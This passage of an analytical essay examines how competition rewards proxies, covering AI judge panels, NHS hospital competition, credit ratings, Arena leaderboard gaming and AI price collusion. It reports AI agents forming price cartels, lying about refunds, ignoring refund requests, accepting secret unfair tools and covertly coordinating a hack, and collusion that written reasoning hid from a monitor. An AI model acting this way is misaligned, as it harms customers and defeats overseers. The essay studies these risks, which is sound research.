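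Part of the trend could also come from mistakes in the benchmarks, since a modest number of wrong official answers could make strong models look much more alike than weak ones. Afrin and Shihab's warning about noisy checks applies here, because a wrong official answer makes every good model look wrong at once. Suppose 4% of the official answers to two-choice questions are wrong, and two models each give the true answer 96% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each would score about 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.46. For two models that are right only 65% of the time, the same faulty answers would produce a correlation of less than 0.02.

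Nobody has shown how much of the measured correlation has this cause. Hossain and colleagues also tested the three frontier models on human judgements about safety, where the models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. Either the models share a mistake there or they share a standard that the raters didn't apply, but the effect is the same for a developer who wants to satisfy those raters.

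### Which kinds of diversity help

Rewording the instructions makes almost no difference. Kohli's panel counted as 2.15 to 2.18 judges under every wording, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Using different random seeds in the last stage of training helps a little. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge that differed only in its seed, the count rose by 0.11. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining runs help more, though all of their runs used the same kind of text and all the reward models for a task learned from the same task data. These similarities probably explain some of the gaming they couldn't remove.

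Using models from different owners makes their mistakes differ less than one might expect. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors, for pairs from the same company or family and for pairs from different ones.

| Test | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
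| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The three most similar pairs of judges in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. Claude and Gemini were the most similar, at 0.60. Companies train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so adding a judge from another company may provide little new information.

Ownership still affects favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. A judge from another company at least isn't from the same model family as the model it rates. But separate ownership doesn't help if all the owners profit from the same verdict. That violates the convex hull condition, as it did when two drug makers both wanted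 more treatment.

Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3% on the same questions. The effective number measures how much a panel improves on its typical member, so adding poor judges can raise it while making the panel's answers worse. On the safety judgements, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

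Adding people to a panel of models should reduce the blind spots its members share. Kohli estimated that ten human opinions counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. Human raters also share weaknesses, though, and they are slow and expensive.

The largest gain should come from a different method of checking, such as running a program, looking up a fact or measuring a molecule's binding with a second type of instrument. The ten judges from earlier, with a correlation of 0.5, select a winner of quality 2.01. Adding one check that is no more accurate than any of them, but whose errors are independent of theirs, raises the winner's quality to 2.07 if all eleven votes count equally. That is higher than an unlimited number of the original judges could reach. If the check instead gets the best weight, about 35%, the quality rises to 2.15.

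The buyer needs to know which errors are independent to choose that weight, and can't learn this from the judges' scores. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the panel on a small set of cases with trusted answers. A small set can expose a common blind spot, but it can't rule out rare ones. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the errors of real judges with 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimated that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Collecting that many is feasible for maths problems because they have known correct answers. For legal advice or a research plan, each trusted answer might take an expert hours, and the experts might not agree.

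## Whether buyers can see what competition should reward

A trusted answer or an independent test reduces gaming only if it affects who gets the work. In a market, buyers decide that, so competition pushes sellers to improve whatever buyers can observe. This rewards quality when buyers can see it, but when they can see only a proxy, a seller that spends its effort on anything else loses business.

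Suppose a hospital's staff can spend extra hours on better care or on shorter waiting times. Patients get a benefit of 2√c from c hours spent on care and √w from w hours spent on shortening waits. Without rivals, the staff work 5 extra hours and divide them as is best for patients. Competition makes them work 10, but they divide those hours to attract patients, who notice shorter waits fully and better care only partly.

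| Situation | Hours on care | Hours on waits | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Competition, patients notice all the benefit of care | 8 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Competition, patients notice a quarter of it | 2 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Competition, patients notice a tenth of it | 0.4 | 9.6 | 4.3 |

When patients notice a quarter of the benefit of better care, competition makes care worse, but patients still gain overall because waiting times fall so much. Competition leaves them worse off only if they notice less than a sixth of the benefit. A decline in hidden quality therefore doesn't prove that competition did more harm than good, though people may reasonably refuse to accept more deaths in exchange for shorter waits.

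### Two rounds of hospital competition in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice. In 1991 the government separated the local health authorities, which paid for care, from the hospitals, which then had to compete for contracts. The two sides could negotiate over price and quality, but the authorities had very little information about quality.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used the death rate after heart attacks to measure hospital quality that the authorities couldn't see. A hospital's exposure to competition depended on how many others were within 30 minutes' drive. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it, so the researchers could compare hospitals with many and few rivals under different policies. They found that competition shortened waiting times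 but raised heart-attack deaths, and concluded that hospitals had neglected unmeasured quality to shorten the waits that buyers could see. According to the trade publication Hospital Healthcare, the decline in quality more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology.

The second round began in 2006. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five providers for hospital care, and a new booking system showed the waiting time at each. From 2007 a public website also showed infection rates and death rates adjusted for patients' risk. The government set a fixed price for almost every treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper.

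In *Death by Market Power* (2011), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the hospitals' squared market shares. The index is 1 if a single hospital has every patient and 0.25 if four hospitals have equal shares. A good hospital draws patients from its rivals, so high quality could itself make a market look concentrated. To avoid this, they calculated the shares from patients' predicted choices, which depended mainly on distance.

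After the reform, a 10% lower index was associated with 2.46% fewer heart-attack deaths, or about a third of a percentage point at the average death rate of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes also fell, by a smaller proportion, and spending didn't rise. The same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed almost no effect, so the result probably doesn't reflect an older trend. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the version published in 2013, reports a survival rate 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

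The two rounds of reform are consistent with the idea that competition rewards what buyers observe, but they don't test it on its own, because the second reform changed prices as well as information. Economic theory predicts that hospitals will compete on quality when a regulator fixes prices at a profitable level, but it makes no general prediction when hospitals can also compete on price. Fixed prices might therefore explain much of the difference between the two rounds.

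Heart-attack patients also didn't choose their hospital. Ambulances took them to the nearest one, while the new choices applied to planned treatment. This strengthens the study in one way, because a hospital had little to gain from gaming its heart-attack figures. But it means competition for one group of patients improved care for another, and the study doesn't show how. Better management is one possible explanation. The American Economic Association's summary cites a 2015 survey in which English hospitals with more competition tended to be better managed.

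Competition had no detectable effect on waiting times or on rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, although patients could see both. Gaynor and colleagues point out that an earlier government campaign had already cut waits sharply and that MRSA rates depend partly on what happens outside hospitals. Even so, if competition simply improved whatever patients could see, both measures should have improved.

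Other researchers doubt the size of the benefit. In a commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, one critic objected to "heroic but dubious assumptions" in this work, such as that hospital records reliably identify heart attacks and that adjusting death rates accounts for differences between patients, and thought the benefit was marginal at best. Bevan and Skellern, reviewing the evidence in the *BMJ*, questioned whether it justified extending hospital competition. American studies of Medicare, which also pays hospitals fixed prices, have mixed results. Most of the studies Gaynor and colleagues list found fewer deaths where hospitals faced more competition, but one found no effect and another, in Los Angeles, found more deaths.

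### Customers who want a lenient judge

Being able to see quality doesn't help if the customer wants something else. A car owner who pays a garage for an emissions test wants a pass, while the public wants an accurate result. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

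Suppose a regular customer is worth $100 in future profit. A garage with one rival might have a 10% chance of losing the customer if it fails their car, an average loss of $10. With many rivals nearby, the chance might be 40% and the average loss $40. An expected fine of $25 for a false pass would deter the first garage but not the second. The study is observational, and garages with many rivals may test different kinds of cars. But the loss of failed customers is consistent with owners shopping for leniency.

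Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until Fitch grew large enough to compete with them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default.

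If ratings had risen only because companies had become safer, the ratings should have predicted default at least as well as before. But Fitch's growth wasn't a controlled experiment, and Fitch may have expanded most where ratings were becoming less reliable for other reasons.

Reputation should restrain a rating agency, because investors will eventually ignore ratings that prove worthless. The 2009 draft of *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn) suggests that this restraint is weaker when new competitors can enter. An agency that expects to rate half of all bonds for many years has more to lose by ruining its name than one that expects to rate a third.

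The effect of competition among judges therefore depends on who pays them. Judges paid by the company they assess gain business by being lenient, while judges paid by the people who rely on their verdicts can gain business by being accurate, provided that someone later finds out who was right. A bond investor, for example, eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. But even investors may have mixed motives. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", partly because investors who already own a bond don't want agencies to downgrade it.

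Letting a seller choose the judge can inflate scores even when every judge is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond with independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. An investor who sees all three ratings can average them to reduce the error. If the company publishes only the highest, that rating is too high by 0.85 on average. This is the best-of-K effect again, with three judges and one candidate. Independent errors now help the seller, so a panel of judges protects the buyer only if the buyer sees every rating.

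### Many entries on one leaderboard

AI developers compete for position on Arena, a public ranking that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

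On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased models on the ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, and published only the score of the model they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the three months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the ranking.

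The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In both cases, a developer that could publish the higher score would gain several places.

Arena's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They replied that any developer could test several variants, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. They estimated that choosing the luckiest variant would add around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected this gain to disappear as new votes arrived. They also objected that a simulation in the study, which showed a gain of about 100 points, relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much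 scores vary. The study describes the simulation inconsistently, attributing a gain of about 100 points to 10 variants in one place and about 50 points to 20 variants in another.

The margin of error partly supports both sides. Each identical copy had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The luckiest of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to gain several places, but the advantage would shrink with more votes.

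New votes remove luck, but they can't correct a difference between what voters like and what makes a model useful. If 27 variants differ in how charming they are, testing finds the most charming one, and it will stay ahead however many people vote. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They later defended testing before release, saying that helping models satisfy millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing" (quoted in The Decoder). That is right if voters' preferences are the target, but they are only a proxy for what a company needs if it wants correct code or accurate legal research.

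Developers can also train on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the ranking, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received less than a third combined. To measure how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from Arena's visitors, with an AI judge in place of voters.

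| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard, measured against a fixed Llama model, more than doubled, while the score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard isn't the same as Arena, because people don't vote on it. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlated 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained to do well on one of them. MMLU is also a poor measure of how well a model answers open-ended requests. Still, the experiment shows that training on one measure can produce a large gain that doesn't carry over to another.

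Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the 30 April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses scores that are high by luck. A developer that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately, so they remain free to search for whatever voters like. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and for the publication of every score.

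Arena now also sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and its annualised revenue from them had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore its customers, as bond issuers are for the rating agencies. The parallel is incomplete because developers buy analysis, not a place in the ranking, the public still casts the votes, and businesses choosing a model have reason to pay for accuracy. There is no evidence that Arena has favoured its customers. The risk of favouritism would grow if several rankings competed for developers' money, since a developer could take its business to the one that made its models look best.

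IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that investors valued the AI model evaluation platform Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena argued then that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party. It has added an alignment ranking, which measures whether models take unrequested actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. If buyers use this ranking, developers can compete on honesty. But visitors may not notice a false claim of success unless they check the work, so the ranking could also reward models that make such claims convincingly.

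### A debate with and without a fair judge

Rankings put pressure on developers, who then change their models. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead put models in direct competition. Four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told each model that there could be only one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". In a third version, a separate AI judge also commented on every proposal and scored it on criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty.

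Accuracy is the share of responses that contained the right answer. Factuality is the average score, from 0 to 1, that an AI checker gave to the claims in a response after searching the web. The over-competition score combines another AI model's ratings of boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
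|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition did the most damage on the open-ended tasks, which had no answer key. The fair judge reversed about 60% of the loss in factuality on research questions and about 40% on essays. It also made the models behave better on factual questions, but their accuracy there fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. If the judge often couldn't tell which guess was right, it may have rewarded answers that looked sound, which would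 make its score another proxy.

Flattery also increased considerably when the judge praised certain models and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. Letting the models vote on one another's proposals reduced over-competition, roughly as the fair judge did. But as models were eliminated over the rounds, voters increasingly disparaged their rivals to protect themselves.

This experiment compares the same models with and without rivalry, which *Moloch's Bargain* does not do. But the competitive instructions introduced both rivalry and the threat of removal, so the results can't separate their effects. The models also had nothing real at stake. They may have been acting out a ruthless contest because the instructions described one, in which case a less dramatic description might have had much less effect.

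### How far the comparison with firms holds

In most of these cases, competitors gave the chooser more of what the chooser could see and wanted. Competition reliably serves the target only when the chooser can see the target and wants it. The health authorities of the 1990s presumably wanted patients to survive but couldn't see which hospitals were safest. Car owners can see exactly what they are getting but don't want an accurate test. Buyers of AI can be in either position. A company that buys a coding agent wants working software but may see only that the tests pass. An employee with a report due Friday may be happy with an agent that produces something plausible, even if the employer wouldn't be.

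The evidence from firms may understate the danger with AI, because AI developers can try many more versions of their product. Meta could compare 27 versions of a model and keep the most popular one, but a hospital can't do the same with versions of itself.

Doctors usually care whether patients live, which may be why competition for planned treatment also helped people with heart attacks. In Braganza's model, only this kind of concern for the underlying goal stopped the drift towards the proxy, and an AI agent may not have it. When customers leave, the developer loses income but the agent doesn't, so the market can improve the agent's behaviour only through changes the developer decides to make.

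On the other hand, AI work can be much easier to inspect than a hospital's. A buyer can give two agents the same job, run each several times and read a log of every step, while nobody can treat the same patient twice to compare surgeons. Such tests make quality more visible if the agent behaves the same way outside them, but peralice's results with Fable 5.2 give reason to doubt that it does. A buyer can avoid this problem by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished jobs after delivery, because the agent has no special test to recognise.

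## Whether competing agents collude

Competition ties a seller's profit to how well it serves customers, because a rival can take those customers with a lower price or better work. Profit is then a proxy for good service. If all the sellers collude to keep prices high or drop an expensive safety check, each earns more while its customers get less, and a customer who catches one seller doing this gains little by switching to another. This is proxy gaming by a group, and it can occur even when every seller has a narrow task and a small budget.

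Researchers have studied collusion over prices the most, but sellers can collude over anything that affects profit. For instance, banks have colluded to rig a benchmark interest rate, and an AI reviewer could pass a supplier's bad code in return for lenient reviews of its own code.

### Why punishment defines a cartel

High prices don't prove collusion, since firms may have misjudged their market. The threat that members will punish a cheater holds a cartel together. Collusion is tacit if firms keep to the profitable outcome without making an agreement.

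Most experiments on collusion by AI use the same pricing game. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit, and in every period they choose their prices at the same moment. Each customer buys from one firm or from neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Multiplying each firm's share by its margin gives its profit per potential customer.

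| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, firm 1 gains about 0.07 in any period it undercuts firm 2. If firm 2 never reacts, firm 1 should undercut at once and keep doing so. If firm 2 responds by dropping to the competitive price, firm 1 loses about 0.11 in every later period.

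Let C be the profit from keeping to the high price, D the profit in the period of cheating and N the competitive profit. A firm values profit one period later at a fraction δ of profit now. If the rival punishes forever, cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

Here the right-hand side is about 0.4, so even fairly impatient firms would keep the price up.

### Pricing programs and petrol stations

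In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would find such threats by themselves. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price its firm could charge next, given the prices both firms charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

In each period, a program usually picked the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picked one at random. It then updated the entry it had used:

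new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α sets how far one period's result moves the estimate. The programs chose at random less often over time, and their behaviour stopped changing after hundreds of thousands of periods. They couldn't send messages, and they had no information about demand and no instructions to cooperate.

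Profits generally settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In the table above, 80% of the way would be a profit of about 0.315 per firm. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next several periods. The cut usually lost money for the program that made it, so the programs had learned to collude, keeping prices high by punishing cuts.

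Economists still argue over how often learning programs collude in this sense, because some high prices come from how the programs explore rather than from collusion. A firm also probably wouldn't let a program set prices at random for hundreds of thousands of periods.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. In a 2020 working paper, they found that in places with exactly two competing stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, starting about a year later. If the software had only helped stations respond to demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. The delay also fits programs that needed time to learn. But price records can't show what a station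 would have done if its neighbour had cheated.

Language models can reach high prices without the long period of random pricing. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, gave them a place to keep notes, and had them play the pricing game for 300 periods. The researchers didn't mention collusion in the instructions, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the researchers added to the prompt that a lower price usually sells more.

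Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, kept prices high even when the prompt forbade collusion. The agents' written reasoning was also a poor guide to whether they were colluding, because the researchers could steer it towards extreme collusion or fierce competition without another language model detecting the difference in the text.

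### Cloned markets and forced cheating

Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from what their agents wrote and partly from how each agent's price followed its rival's earlier price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that firms' prices move together even when each firm maximises only its current profit. When a rival cuts its price, such a firm cuts its own by 29% to 44% as much. To distinguish this response from punishment, Tran and Yu tested what agents do when a rival cheats.

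Tran and Yu stopped a running market and copied it, including each agent's history, notes and future random draws. In one copy they forced an agent to cut its price for a single period, and in the other they changed nothing. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and the forced agent drops to 1.63, a rival that then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the untouched one has matched the whole cut. Tran and Yu counted the rival's response as enforcement only if it was larger than a profit-maximiser's would be and the forced cut was unprofitable.

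The method did detect agents that punish price cuts. In Tran and Yu's own version of the Q-learning experiment, profits settled 86% of the way to the monopoly level. When one agent cut its price, its rivals responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money.

Small language models learned different things depending on the rival they trained against. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn more profit more likely. After training against copies of itself, the model charged its cost plus half a unit, whatever its rival did. The resulting price of 1.5 was close to the competitive price of 1.47, but the model had learned only a fixed markup that did not adjust to the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, it still added half a unit and charged 10.5, although the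 competitive price had risen to about 14.7.

A second version of the model trained against a scripted rival that copied its last price. It learned to keep prices high because the rival matched any cut one period later. Tran and Yu then paired this model with a copy of itself. Both charged 2, twice their cost, and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But each had learned only to avoid price cuts, not to retaliate against them. When either one cut its price by 10%, the other did not react, and the one that made the cut gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit.

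A third version trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this model also charged 2 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish this pair from the previous one. But each copy fully matched a 10% cut by the other, and in the first training run the copy that cut its price lost 18% of one period's competitive profit.

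The enforcement was weak. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable. The models did not learn in any run to answer cheating with a costly price war, though this would have deterred the cheating rival and earned them more. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one reply in ten during training, the models learned it in every run, but mostly for situations like those in which it had been forced.

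Behavior that looked like collusion also appeared in a simulated financial market. Traders make more by placing large orders, but large orders also move the price against them, so a cartel would trade less. Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. At one level of market activity, this produced profits as high as a cartel's. The model traded the same way even when it had no rival to collude with.

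Tran and Yu prompted nine models to set prices without further training, and only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It fully matched a 10% cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but never retaliated. One open model was instructed to care only about the current period, yet it still showed the link between current and past prices that Fish and colleagues had treated as evidence of punishment.

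These results undermine the practice of inferring collusion from prices, which most earlier work on language models relied on. They don't rule out that frontier models can run a cartel, because the trained models were tiny, there were few runs of each kind, and Tran and Yu tested no frontier models from companies other than OpenAI.

### The same loss, but a different remedy

Customers lose the same amount whether or not anyone enforces the price. Under the game's demand formula, raising the price from 1.47 to 2 costs customers 0.44 per period, while the two firms together gain only 0.22. Sales also fall by almost a third.

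But the remedies differ. If neither agent would punish a price cut, either firm's owner could gain by telling its agent to charge less, and a new competitor could undercut both without starting a price war. If the agents match every cut, a newcomer has less to gain, and a regulator has to weaken the matching, for example by making rivals' prices harder to observe. Agents that misjudge the market need better information or training. A programme that rewards cartel members for confessing would not help with these agents, because they have no collusion to confess.

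Competition law mainly targets agreements between people, so it doesn't fit well whether AI agents are coordinating or merely behaving alike. Two copies of a model that both charge twice their cost by default haven't agreed to anything. The distinction also matters for proxy gaming. Several AI judges that approve the same bad answer may be protecting one another, but the correlated errors found among models from different companies would look the same from outside. Using more independent judges would fix correlated errors, while stopping judges from protecting one another requires removing whatever they gain by doing so.

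### Price-fixing at the vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so unlike in the pricing game, an agent can propose a cartel in words.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel early in 2026, that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the model praised its own "pricing coordination". According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published by Andon Labs in May, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and it did not engage in the other practices.

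Anthropic had found that the part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents contributed to misbehaviour, and it left that part out when it trained Opus 4.8. Such training could plausibly teach a model that ruthlessness is rewarded. The improvement in Opus 4.8 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a new model differs from the last in many ways. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7, though Andon Labs thought this was partly because its longer reasoning used up its memory faster.

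The improvement didn't carry over to Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that among Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten. But the emails also suggest that Fable 5 was more collusive. It sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large, which implies at least 12 times as many emails about coordination.

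Cartels are harder to maintain than to propose. In a July test that Reece (2026) describes, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle to be the cheapest seller.

Opus 5 was an even less reliable partner. It proposed or joined several price schemes and broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later suggested that the sellers set minimum prices or divide the products among themselves.

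Many of these agreements barely counted as cartels by the enforcement test, because members cheated as soon as it suited them. Customers benefit from the cheating, but they save little if the price only drops from an agreed floor of $2.15 to $2.14. How much further it falls depends on whether the sellers keep undercutting each other or negotiate another truce.

Opus 5 also gamed its proxy on its own. TechRepublic reported that it refunded customers only $8.54 over six Arena runs, while Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead of it. Opus 5 once wrote in its reasoning that it could save money by ignoring refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty. Miller and Drexler's honest traders depended on customers being able to punish a seller that cheated them, which customers in the simulation apparently couldn't do.

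### Agents offered a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) measured models' willingness to collude by offering them secret help that they could share with one partner in a game against other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the help as unfair to the others. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

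Those refusals depended on the wording. When the offer left out the word "unfair" and other hostile language, Claude accepted one kind of help 100% of the time and the other 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Raising ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%.

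In trial games with small open models, the partners protected each other and scored about three times as much as before, while inequality between players rose. Games encourage players to seek an advantage, so a model might accept secret help in a card game but refuse it at work. Removing the instruction to maximise points lowered acceptance for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but none of the open models changed their answers. Agents have also coordinated covertly outside games. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly worked together to hack another company.

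### Reasons to expect collusion to fail

Drexler's 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, gives the most developed argument that designers can prevent collusion. Critics of his services model had objected that highly capable AI systems would cooperate with one another against the people using them to check each other's work. Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that designers control, such as how similar the systems are, what they remember and how they can communicate.

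One system might propose a plan while others criticise it, estimate its effects or look for signs of deception. If developers train the systems on different data for different objectives, give them no shared history and limit their messages to the task, the systems have little opportunity to collude and no common interest in doing so. Adding systems makes collusion harder, because a single honest critic can expose the rest. Developers can also reward critics for finding faults.

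Firms in the pricing experiments have almost none of the features Drexler recommended, so the experiments don't refute his argument. The firms play identical roles, meet the same rival hundreds of times, see all its moves and gain from the same outcome. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists similar conditions for stable collusion among people: a small group that interacts repeatedly, can observe its members and faces little risk from newcomers or outside monitors. By the same reasoning, Drexler's argument gives little assurance against collusion in a market where three or four general models compete for the same customers year after year.

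Zeng and Rudzicz's study provides a little evidence for Drexler. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the unfair offers every time, but they often chose Claude as their partner and Claude refused, so only 3% to 30% of their attempts produced an alliance. One unwilling system can therefore block a scheme if the other agents happen to approach it. Claude's answers to the neutral offer suggest that designers shouldn't count on the same system to refuse every time.

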